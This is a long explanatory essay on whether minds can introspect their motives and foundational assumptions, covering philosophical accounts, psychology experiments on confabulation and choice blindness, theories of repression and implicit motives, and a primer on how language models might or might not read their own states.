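# Whether a mind can report its own deepest motives and assumptions, and whether machines share the limit

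## The claim that a mind cannot report what it rests on

Introspection is the way people learn about their own current mental states without observing themselves from outside. Few philosophers would count learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror as introspection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010). In philosophy, the term ordinarily covers only processes aimed at one's own mind, in the present or the immediate past. Doctors, pollsters and psychologists rely on introspection whenever they ask people what they feel or want. Philosophers have long suspected that it cannot reach whatever moves a mind or supports its reasoning. Researchers now ask whether the same is true of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which also make fluent statements about themselves.

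### How strong the claim is

The mildest form of the claim is that people often do not know their motives. A much stronger form is that no human can know the foundations of their own thinking. The strongest form extends this to every possible mind, including animals and machines. Evidence for a weaker form does not establish a stronger one, though the forms are easy to confuse. Experiments in which people misidentify the cause of a choice support the mildest form, but those people might do better with practice. Showing that no human could do better requires an argument about how human minds work, and that argument may not apply to a machine that works differently.

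Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), considered a person who makes a great sacrifice to do the right thing and, after the most searching self-examination, finds no motive except duty strong enough to explain it. Kant argued that the real cause may still have been a hidden impulse of self-love, and that the person may have credited duty because it was more flattering. He wrote that "we can never fully get behind the covert incentives." This claim applies to all human beings, but it concerns only certainty about motives. People may still discover some of their motives, but failing to find a discreditable one does not prove that there was none.

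A century later, Nietzsche (1887) made a more sweeping claim in *On the Genealogy of Morality*: "We remain strange to ourselves out of necessity." He gives little support for the necessity, which he introduces at the end of the paragraph. He compares scholars to someone lost in thought who hears the clock strike noon and wonders afterwards what hour it was. They have never looked for themselves, he writes, because their hearts were elsewhere. This describes neglect, which people can remedy. Some readers take the whole preface as an invitation to seek self-knowledge by a longer route, through the history of one's values.

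In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a text about building artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that "the foundations of the mind are not open to introspection." His example is memory. A person can remember a birthday party but cannot remember it being encoded by their hippocampus, a brain structure involved in forming memories. So by "foundations" he meant machinery, and a person's inability to perceive that machinery is little evidence of whether they could state the premises they reason from. He was also writing about humans, and he later warned in the same text that humans, as products of evolution, are poor examples of minds in general.

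None of these writers claims that every mind is unable to report what it rests on. An argument for that claim would have to depend on something that any self-describing system shares, whatever it is made of.

The claim also depends on what "cannot know" means. A neuroscientist who has studied the brain knows that her hippocampus encodes memories, but she lacks privileged access to the encoding. Privileged access is access to one's own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence does not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates two ideas that philosophers attach to the phrase. One is that people's beliefs about their own minds are especially secure. The other is that people reach these beliefs by a method nobody else can use to learn about their minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* illustrates the method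 with happiness, which a person can typically recognize in herself without observing her own behavior.

Neither idea requires perfection. Suppose Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist tells her that she doesn't, and Kate believes him. She now has a false belief about her own attitude and doesn't recognize the trust she really has. Few if any philosophers today think that people are always immune to such errors, and no major one thinks that introspection can reach everything in the mind. Nearly all philosophers would therefore accept the mild claim, but they disagree about how far the limit extends and what causes it.

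### What might be hidden

Suppose a man turns down a job in another city and says that the salary was too low. "The salary is too low" is the *content* of a thought, and he can report it. The *process* is whatever his mind did with the figures, the photographs of the office and his mood that morning. His *motive*, the state that moved him to refuse, may have been the salary or a fear of failing at the work. His reasoning also relied on *foundational assumptions*, which he did not derive from anything else, such as the assumption that his memories are mostly of events that happened. These are the "deepest axioms" of the strong claim.

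People are best at reporting the contents of their minds. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a psychology paper famous for its doubts about self-report, grants that everyone has a large store of private facts and can know some of them with "near certainty": their personal history, what they are attending to, and what they currently sense. Almost everyone would agree that people also know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

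People often cannot report the mental process that produced an answer. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name recalls it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they usually say "I don't know, it just came to me." One acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson insisted that he did know. He had first thought of his uncle's last name, which happened to be his mother's maiden name. But the uncle's name was only an intermediate result, and he had not explained how he retrieved it. Much of what feels like watching one's own mind at work may likewise be noticing a series of results without observing the processes that produced them.

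Desires and intentions are among the states that philosophers most often treat as open to introspection, but unconscious motives are a standard example of something people must learn about in themselves much as they learn about it in others. Past motives are harder to report, because a person who asks why they left a partner last month is relying on memory and inference, which strictly speaking is not introspection. However, Wilson later conceded, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that when conscious thinking causes a response, the person does have privileged access to the cause. If the man with the job offer did the sums and refused because of them, his explanation is right and he is well placed to give it.

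Foundational assumptions are hard to report for a different reason. A motive is a state that one person can have and another can lack, but an assumption may be only the way a mind reasons, in which case nothing is stored for anyone to look up.

### Two senses of the unconscious

People usually explain why so much is hidden by appealing to "the unconscious," a term with two quite different meanings. Freud (1912), in *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis*, started from an experiment in which a physician orders a hypnotized person to carry out some action half an hour after waking. The person wakes, remembers nothing of the hypnosis, and at the appointed time feels an impulse to carry out the action and does so without knowing why. Freud concluded that an idea can be active while unconscious, so some ideas must stay unconscious for a reason other than weakness. He called ideas that are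 merely latent, like a memory nobody is thinking of at the moment, "foreconscious," and kept "unconscious" for those that stay out of consciousness however strong they become. These ideas are repressed, meaning that "living forces" in the mind oppose them. Freud thought such an idea could still break through with enough effort.

Freud did not use "unconscious" entirely consistently. By 1915 he was insisting that the repressed is only one part of the unconscious (LacanOnline, *Reading 'The Unconscious'*, 2010). But the repressed part, which opposing forces keep out of consciousness, is what made his theory distinctive.

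The cognitive unconscious, which Wilson and Dunn (2004) call the "adaptive unconscious" in *Self-Knowledge*, is the ordinary work of perception, attention, learning and judgment that goes on outside awareness. It is hidden because of how the mind is put together, not because anyone is motivated to hide it, and no amount of introspection will reveal it. In an experiment they cite, joggers who had just finished a long run judged a hill to be steeper when they answered in words, but were as accurate as before when they set a tilting board to match the slope. Some part of the visual system had registered the angle correctly, but the part that produced the spoken answer did not use that information.

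A person who has repressed a motive ought to be able to report it once the resistance is lifted, but if the mind's architecture hides the motive, the person has to learn about it from outside, by studying their own behavior or listening to people who have studied it. The architectural limit could also apply to machines, because a machine with nothing to repress could still have an architecture in which most of its states never influence what it says about itself.

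The word "subconscious" blurs this distinction. The psychologist Pierre Janet used it in 1889 for an awareness beneath critical thought, and people now use it in everyday speech for both meanings. Someone who says "subconsciously I wanted to fail" is talking roughly like Freud, while "my subconscious drives the car" refers to the cognitive kind and doesn't imply that anything is being held back.

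### The steps of a report

A self-report is any statement that a person or machine makes about its own states, whatever produced the statement. Before anyone can learn about a hidden state from one, several things have to go right:

1. The state exists in a form that something could read. A disposition spread thinly over a billion connections may fail here.
2. Some other process in the same system reads the state, meaning that it takes the state as an input and forms a representation of it. A representation of another representation in the same system is a *meta-representation*.
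3. The reading is about that state, and not about something that merely tends to accompany it, such as the situation the person is in.
4. The reading becomes words. A language may have no word for the state, or the speaker may pick the wrong one.
5. A listener understands the words and has some way to check them.

A report that passes the first four steps is a *grounded report*, meaning that the state it describes caused it, so a change in the state would have changed the report. Many philosophers similarly require introspection to detect a state that already existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a self-description that fails this requirement. A person says silently, "I am saying to myself in silent inner speech, 'haecceities of applesauce.'" The statement is true, and the speaker knows it is, but saying it made it true, so there was no earlier state to detect.

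A *confabulation* is an invented account of one's own states or reasons, given sincerely and so not a lie. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked to explain a response often use a theory to infer a plausible cause, then report that cause as if they had observed it. When the plausible cause is the real one, the report is correct. A self-report can therefore be accurate without being grounded in introspection, so a high rate of correct answers does not by itself show that anyone has introspected.

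They suggested a way to tell the difference, using stockbrokers as an example. Suppose a broker describes how much weight he gives to a company's growth and to its earnings, and his description fits his actual judgments fairly well. He is then asked how the broker at the next desk weighs those factors. If his answer about his neighbor predicts his own judgments just as well, his self-description adds nothing beyond general knowledge of brokers. The comparison works for any system that can describe both itself and others.

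The listener's step is harder than it looks. A brain scan can indicate that someone is in pain only because researchers first matched scans against what people said they felt, so it is not an independent check.

These steps can also be used to challenge the strong claims. Anyone who holds that no mind can report its foundations should be able to say which step must fail and why it must fail in every mind.

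### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given "The capital of France is," it assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next, with a high probability for "Paris." The program picks a likely candidate, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A chatbot produces its whole answer this way, including any statements about itself.

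A neural network does the calculation through a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in *layers*. The program first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Each layer transforms those lists, drawing on information from earlier in the text, and passes the result to the next. Large models have dozens of layers, sometimes more than a hundred, and the last one produces the probabilities.

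The network uses two kinds of numbers. The *weights* are fixed numbers, billions of them or more, that determine how the network processes any input. They are set during training, when the network predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. The *activations* are temporary numbers that the network computes while processing an input, and they change from one input to the next. A pattern of activations is the nearest thing a model has to a passing thought, and the nearest thing to a lasting disposition is in its weights.

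Developers then train the model further on a narrower set of examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. This turns a program that continues any text into an assistant that answers questions politely. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to give a model a new habit or preference. Because they know what they added, they can compare it with the model's description of itself.

Later layers of a neural network take the activations of earlier layers as input, so one part of the network can in principle read what another part is computing. The network computes with its weights but never receives them as input, so whatever it can report about them has to come through their effects on activations or from text that describes the model. The training text is also full of people describing their own feelings and reasons. A model that has learned to continue such text can produce a convincing account of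 an inner life whether or not anything inside it matches, so a fluent account is no evidence that the model has read any of its own states.

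## How people learn what is in their own minds, and where they go wrong

People also describe themselves fluently, and it is not obvious how they do it. If a friend asks Ana whether she thinks her sister is honest, Ana can say yes at once, without first watching her own behavior around her sister. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, four of which differ widely on where the limit of self-knowledge lies.

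### Four accounts of self-knowledge

Ana may learn what she believes by looking inward. David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), argued that in introspection one part of the brain scans another, and he compared this to the sense that tells people where their limbs are. William Lycan later developed this *inner sense* account by proposing internal monitors that pick up information about other mental states. If they are right, one of Ana's monitors detects her belief about her sister, and she reports it. The monitor and the belief are separate, so a faulty monitor could register a belief that Ana does not have, and she cannot introspect any state that her monitors do not reach. This limit depends on how her brain is wired, and a brain with different wiring would have a different limit.

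Sydney Shoemaker objected to the inner-sense view, which holds that people perceive their own beliefs. If that were so, he argued, a perfectly rational person could be "self-blind", meaning that she would have beliefs and understand what a belief is, but could learn about her own only by watching what she did. Shoemaker thought nobody could be like this, because a rational person would see that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it is," and would in general talk and act just like someone who knew her own beliefs. A defender of inner sense can reply that acting as if you know something is not the same as knowing it.

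Gareth Evans noticed that people often work out what they believe by thinking about the world rather than looking inward. When asked whether they think there will be a third world war, they consider the same "outward phenomena" as when asked whether there will be one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Ana, likewise, thinks about her sister. Philosophers call this method *transparency*, because she looks through her belief to the thing it is about. Accounts built on it are among the more promising of the last two decades, according to *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

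Alex Byrne stated the method as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Ana can apply the rule only if she already believes her sister is honest, so it gives her a true belief about herself even if her sister is a crook. It works even though her sister's honesty is no evidence about Ana's opinions and there are many truths that Ana does not believe. Her answer is also a grounded report, since she would answer differently if she stopped trusting her sister.

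By following the rule, Ana learns what she concludes when she considers the question. She will not discover a belief that affects her behavior but never comes to mind, and thinking about her sister will not tell her what caused her to trust her sister. Byrne proposes similar rules for desires, in which a person asks whether an option is desirable. These rules are less reliable, because someone can judge a dental checkup desirable and not want one.

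Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), argues that people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others. Gilbert Ryle had already suggested in 1949 that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of other people only in degree, because each of us is always around to observe our own behavior. Carruthers adds that the faculty also uses private evidence. It receives sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, but never a belief or a decision directly. Ana might silently hear herself say "she'd never lie to me" and very quickly interpret this as a sign of trust. The account predicts that people will misread themselves whenever the cues are misleading, make the kind of mistake an observer would make, and not notice that they were interpreting.

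Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), thinks that accounts based on evidence leave out Ana's responsibility for the answer. When her friend asks, she makes up her mind about her sister, and she knows what she believes because she has just decided it. Moran contrasts her with a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts, on her analyst's evidence, that she believes someone betrayed her, but who finds no betrayal when she considers the facts herself. The patient knows about her belief only as a well-informed stranger would. On this view, people should have a special authority over attitudes that respond to their reasons, but not this kind of authority over an itch or a phobia. They should also lose it when an attitude persists after they have decided against it.

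Some of these accounts may be compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they are not all meant to explain the same thing, and that people may use different methods for different states. Ana could settle what she believes by thinking about her sister and still need another way to tell that her foot hurts. The experiments mostly ask people to explain why they acted as they did, which is harder than either.

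### Asking people for their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, many with a worried look, as if they had misunderstood the question.

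In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named the first thing that came to mind in various categories. Some had learned "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. This was not good evidence of awareness, because for some target words more than twice as many students said they had been influenced as could have been.

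People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

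These studies show that people can be wrong, but not how they arrived at their answers. The best evidence on that comes from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

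For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' explanations correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For how much the readers liked the applicant, their correlation was −0.31. On every rating, the readers' explanations closely resembled the outsiders' guesses, whether or not they were right. Apparently both groups used common knowledge about what makes people seem clever or likable, and the readers gained no extra insight from having made the judgments themselves. However, critics soon objected to the statistical tests, reanalyzed the data, and reported signs that the readers had real access to the causes of their judgments.

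Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they predicted the real influences no better than their participants did. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. A word pair may also have been only one of several causes, so a student who credited the Tide box could have named a more important one.

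Ben Newell and David Shanks discussed the stocking study in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), a review that set standards for tests of awareness. A good test should cover the information that actually drove the choice, and should be given soon enough and be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows. Newell and Shanks doubted that position drove the choice of stockings. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and, finding no difference, favored the latest one. In that case they chose by a series of comparisons, and position mattered only because it determined which pair came last, so people who denied that it influenced them were nearly right.

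*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the same study, argues that the skeptics looked at the wrong kind of knowledge. Introspection might reveal the process of deciding, but the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision. I think the distinction is fair, but accepting it concedes a lot, because people who wonder why they took a job or left a partner usually want to know the cause.

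Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), blamed inaccurate reports on the questions and their timing. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they are attending to it. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 out loud can say each intermediate product as it comes up. But if an experimenter asks afterwards about something the person never attended to, such as the position of a pair of stockings, the person can only guess. If Ericsson and Simon are right, people should do much better when they can see what drives their choices and know to watch for it.

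### When people do know what moved them

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies of people under roughly those conditions. In each study, 300 Americans made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards the participants said how much weight they had given each attribute.

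The researchers then worked out the real weights from the choices. In the simplest model they used, the value of a home to a person is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives it. Someone who keeps giving up a better kitchen for a larger home must have a higher weight for size. The researchers also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute, because most people did not use the full calculation. Older studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

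The correlation between a person's reported and real weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people still left averages of 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, when guessing would have given about 17%.

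Morris and colleagues also tested outside observers, who each saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. So the choosers had some private source of information beyond common knowledge and watching what they picked. The result surprised decision scientists, 147 of whom had predicted, on average, a correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

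The conditions were favorable, though, because the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the screen labeled every attribute that could matter, whereas position had no label in the stocking study. A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less insight when 471 people chose between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% had the same top factor in their choices as in their stated ranking, barely more than the roughly 11% expected from random matching. But each person made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating nine weights, and errors in the estimates would hide some real self-knowledge.

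### Defending a choice you did not make

In most of these studies, researchers could show that people as a group were wrong about their reasons, but could not prove that any one person was. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show it for individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times out of fifteen, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

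People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time. Including those they mentioned only in interviews afterwards, they caught at most 26%. Making the two faces less alike did not help them notice more. Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. One person who had chosen a blond woman said he had picked her for her dark hair. Others gave what must have been their original reason, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who was not smiling.

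Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented this *choice blindness* as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. It occurs with food and drink as well as faces. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers before a second taste. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for switches between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

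Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people could do better with help. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, using the same photographs. After some choices, an interviewer left the photograph face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes guiding the student back to the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what happened when the student saw the pictures, what they looked at first and what came next, but never why they made their choice. Students detected 20 of 25 switches (80%) after the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it.

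This large improvement may come from better memory rather than better introspection. A long interview about a face helps people remember it, and that alone would be enough to spot the wrong photograph. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been switched. The students described how they chose in much more detail, and one said she imagined how the woman would react if she said hello, but the experiment could not check whether these descriptions were true.

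Many people may notice the switch and not say so. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In their main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which then showed them the one they had not chosen on eight of thirty trials. They pointed out 56% of the switches as they happened. When the researchers later revealed the trick and gave them a sheet with all the pairs, they picked out 84%. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on switched trials they had not reported at the time.

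Ten people who had said nothing about any switch picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight switches afterwards. Nine of them explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said that they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. These people knew what they had chosen and were going along with what the experimenter seemed to want. They were not confabulating, because people who confabulate believe what they are saying.

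The Tübingen experiment had more switches than the original and no sleight of hand, so we cannot use it to estimate how many of the people in 2005 were being polite. The first switch is the fairest comparison, and there 10 of the 41 people spoke up and 31 identified it later. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports that people mention the mismatch more often when the experimenter seems less reliable. However, Vogel found in a thesis on choice blindness that people miss false feedback even when told to look for it, which politeness cannot explain. Some choice blindness is probably real, but the published detection rates exaggerate it.

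### Inventing a reason and believing it

The clearest cases of sincere invention come from patients whose surgeons cut the *corpus callosum*, the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. It also receives what the eyes see to the right of center, while the right half receives what is to the left. An experimenter can therefore show something only to the half that does not speak.

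Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a young split-brain patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, chose a chicken. His left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked him why, he answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had seen the shovel but not the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does.

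The experimenters knew the real cause and knew that information about it could not have reached P.S.'s speech system in the usual way, so he almost certainly invented his explanation. It is less clear what this shows about other people, because few have had the operation, and in an intact brain the information about the snow would have been available. The result should still worry the rest of us, because P.S. did not say "I don't know" or feel that he had lost access to anything.

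People who haven't had brain surgery also trust their explanations of themselves too much. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people rarely get feedback that would correct these explanations. An insomniac who blames stress for a bad night can always find some. If he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress exhausted him.

Emily Pronin calls people's excessive trust in their own introspection the *introspection illusion*. People look for bias in themselves by searching their thoughts, but they judge other people by their behavior. Because bias usually leaves no trace in conscious thought, they find nothing and conclude that they are less biased than their peers. In experiments that Pronin and Matthew Kugler published in 2007, participants gave little weight to other people's introspective reports, even when those reports were available to read. After reading an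 article about unconscious mental processes, participants no longer rated themselves as less biased than others.

Part of this asymmetry is reasonable, since I can notice my own hesitation but have only your word for yours.

The experiments also measure how much people trust introspection, which is separate from its accuracy. Still, they help explain how someone can be wrong about their reasons for years without suspecting it.

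### Mistakes about present experience

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know the causes of their behavior, but they granted that people know their current sensations. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that even this knowledge is unreliable. Many people believe that they see a wide area clearly at any moment. If they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they are usually surprised by how close to the center it must get before they can identify it. They were wrong about their own visual experience while they were having it.

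Schwitzgebel describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely looks for the anger, finds none and denies it. But he thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he introspects. He suspects that judgments about the world largely drive people's judgments about their experience, and that they should, because judgments about the world are more secure.

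Schwitzgebel had already tested such reports in a 2007 study with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who gives people a beeper that goes off at random and asks them to describe their experience just before the beep. They questioned one woman at length about her reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hurlburt was still optimistic about introspection at the end, and Schwitzgebel was still skeptical. They had no independent measurement to settle the disagreement.

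The argument works better for some experiences than for others. The question of how much of the visual field is clear is fairly theoretical, and people may answer it by assuming that their experience is as detailed as the room around them. A person who has just burned her hand does not rely on such a theory when she says that it hurts. Many philosophers hold that a pain is the way it feels, which would mean that it cannot seem one way and be another. She could still be wrong about whether the pain is throbbing or steady, or worse than it was a minute ago.

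### Which accounts fit the results

Carruthers's account best explains the reasons people invented. If people interpret themselves from the cues they have, then P.S. did what anyone would do on seeing his own hand point to a shovel, and the readers of the job file should have explained themselves much as outsiders would. It is less clear that the account can explain why the people in the studies by Morris and colleagues did so much better than observers. Carruthers can say that they had cues nobody else had, such as muttering "too small" to themselves or noticing where their eyes went first. That may be true, but the more of this private evidence he allows, the less his account differs in practice from one that gives people special access to their own minds.

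Inner sense has the opposite strengths. It easily explains how people could know their own weights, and its defenders can say that no monitor detects the effect of position on a choice of stockings. It does not explain why people fill the gap with a confident story. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who defend a version of it, answer that people detect their current states with a monitor but use ordinary reasoning about minds to explain what caused those states. This fits the results well, though partly because it adds a second mechanism for the cases the first cannot explain.

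The experiments are less relevant to transparency and making up one's mind, because those are accounts of how people know what they believe or intend, and the experiments mostly asked about causes. But a study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1984) is a problem for Moran. They asked people to rate some puzzles, then measured how long they played with each one. The ratings predicted playing time much less well when people had first written down why they liked or disliked the puzzles. Moran could answer that the verdict people reach by considering their reasons is still their own view, but here it was a poor guide to what they would do.

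People therefore seem more likely to learn what is in their own minds by a mixture of methods than by any single one. They appear to know fairly well what they are attending to and which considerations they are deliberately weighing. They know less about how they combine those considerations. When a choice was caused by something they never attended to, they infer the cause from general knowledge and can't feel the difference between inferring it and observing it.

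None of this shows that people can never learn what moved them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged this about their own studies. To show that people could never be accurate, they wrote, researchers would have to interrupt them in the middle of a mental process or coach them in introspection first. A shopper who reads about the stocking study can also allow for the effect of position next time, although she will have learned about it from psychologists rather than through introspection. Almost all of these experiments concerned things that people had little reason to deceive themselves about, such as stockings, jam and photographs of strangers.

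## Why motives might be hidden from the person who has them

People have stronger reasons to deceive themselves about a motive when it would embarrass them. Suppose Daniel offers to chair his tennis club. He says and believes that he wants to be useful, but he is offering mostly because he enjoys being in charge. Freud would have suspected that Daniel had pushed an unwelcome wish out of his mind. Other psychologists would say that one mental system makes him enjoy being in charge and another describes his motives. Some evolutionary theorists would add that a candidate is more convincing when he believes what he says. These explanations differ on how easily Daniel could discover his main motive.

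### Repression

In his 1915 paper "The Unconscious", Freud placed a "censorship" between the unconscious and the thoughts a person can bring to mind. He argued that a person can never be conscious of an instinct itself, only of an idea that represents it. If that idea would cause distress, the censorship keeps it unconscious. The idea keeps pressing for expression, so the mind must make a constant effort to hold it back.

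Towards the end of the paper he proposed, more specifically, that a conscious idea joins the idea of a thing to the word for it, and that repression withholds the word. On this account, Daniel's wish exists and drives him, but he cannot report it because repression keeps it from being put into words.

Freud's evidence came from his patients. He believed that all the symptoms of a patient with hysteria, then a common diagnosis, came from ideas that were "active yet unconscious". He could not observe these ideas, so he inferred them. He defended this by pointing out that people already infer one another's thoughts from what they say and do, and that psychoanalysis only asks them to do the same with themselves. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks unconscious thought is impossible, but it doesn't show that a particular interpretation is right. A patient who is told that he craves power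 may agree because the analyst suggested it, and if he disagrees, the analyst can call that resistance.

Later psychologists looked for repression in the laboratory. In *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control* (2001), Michael Anderson and Collin Green had people learn pairs of words such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then repeatedly showed the first word of some pairs and told people to keep the second from coming to mind. Afterwards people recalled fewer of these words than of words from pairs they had learned but not seen again, even when given a different hint, such as "insect". People can apparently weaken a memory by refusing to think about it, though the effect is small and some other laboratories failed to find it. This also differs considerably from repression, because these people were following an instruction and knew what they were avoiding.

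Jeffrey Green, Constantine Sedikides and Aiden Gregg reported in *Forgotten but not gone* (2008) that people recall criticism of themselves poorly but can still recognize it when they see it again. Neglect would produce this pattern, since people who give a criticism little thought have fewer ways to retrieve it. If the memory were being censored to keep it out of consciousness, recognition should have suffered too.

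These experiments make it plausible that Daniel changes the subject whenever his thoughts get near the truth, and that he gradually forgets the evidence. They don't show that anything in his mind recognizes a forbidden wish, keeps it intact and stops it from becoming conscious. If he is only avoiding the subject, a patient friend could get him to see his motive fairly quickly.

### Two systems of motives

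David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in 1989 that people have two kinds of motive. *Explicit* motives are the values and goals people ascribe to themselves. Schultheiss and Köllner (2021) define *implicit* motives as dispositions that are based on emotional responses to rewards and punishments and that operate outside awareness. Psychologists have mostly studied three implicit motives. A person with a strong need for achievement enjoys mastering difficult tasks, one with a strong need for affiliation enjoys close relationships, and one with a strong need for power enjoys having an impact on others.

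Daniel values service and also enjoys being in charge. On this account, the enjoyment had no part in forming his picture of himself, and he isn't suppressing anything.

Researchers measure explicit motives with questionnaires, on which people rate how well statements describe them. To measure implicit motives, they show people pictures of social situations and ask for a story about each. Trained scorers then count the themes related to each motive. The scoring rules come from experiments in which researchers aroused a motive and recorded how people's stories changed.

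McClelland thought that the two measures predict different behavior. According to Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues (2015), he linked explicit motives to "respondent" behavior, people's immediate responses to specific situations, which often involve a considered decision. He linked implicit motives to "operant" behavior, which people produce without a specific prompt. Studies have found roughly this division, at least for achievement. Daniel's questionnaire might predict whether he volunteers when the club asks for a chairperson, while his stories might predict how often he takes over a conversation.

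If the systems are separate, scores on the two measures should be nearly unrelated. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined results from 56 samples with 6,151 people in total and estimated an overall correlation of 0.13. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power. Overall, the two measures share less than 2% of their variance, so what Daniel says about his need for power would be almost no help in predicting the stories he writes.

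This could still be a fault of the measures. Random error in either test makes a correlation look weaker than it is, and researchers usually correct for this with the formula

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a reliability of 1 means a test has no random error. Köllner and Schultheiss used average reliabilities of about 0.86 for the stories and 0.75 for the questionnaires. Correcting each study in this way raised their overall estimate from 0.095 to 0.13. But the figure for the stories was only the agreement between scorers. Two scorers can agree perfectly about a story that Daniel would never have written on another day, and the authors acknowledged that this was a weak basis for the correction.

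If the real reliability of the stories were only 0.4, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.17. That is still very low, so random error alone probably can't explain the result.

A more serious problem is that the tests may not measure the same thing. In the stories, people imagine responses to particular scenes, whereas on the questionnaires they report how they behave in general. Daniel could honestly say that he doesn't like dominating people and still write about a captain who takes command in a storm. Some researchers have written questionnaires that match the scoring rules for the stories, or use the same pictures. One early attempt found closer agreement, but others did not.

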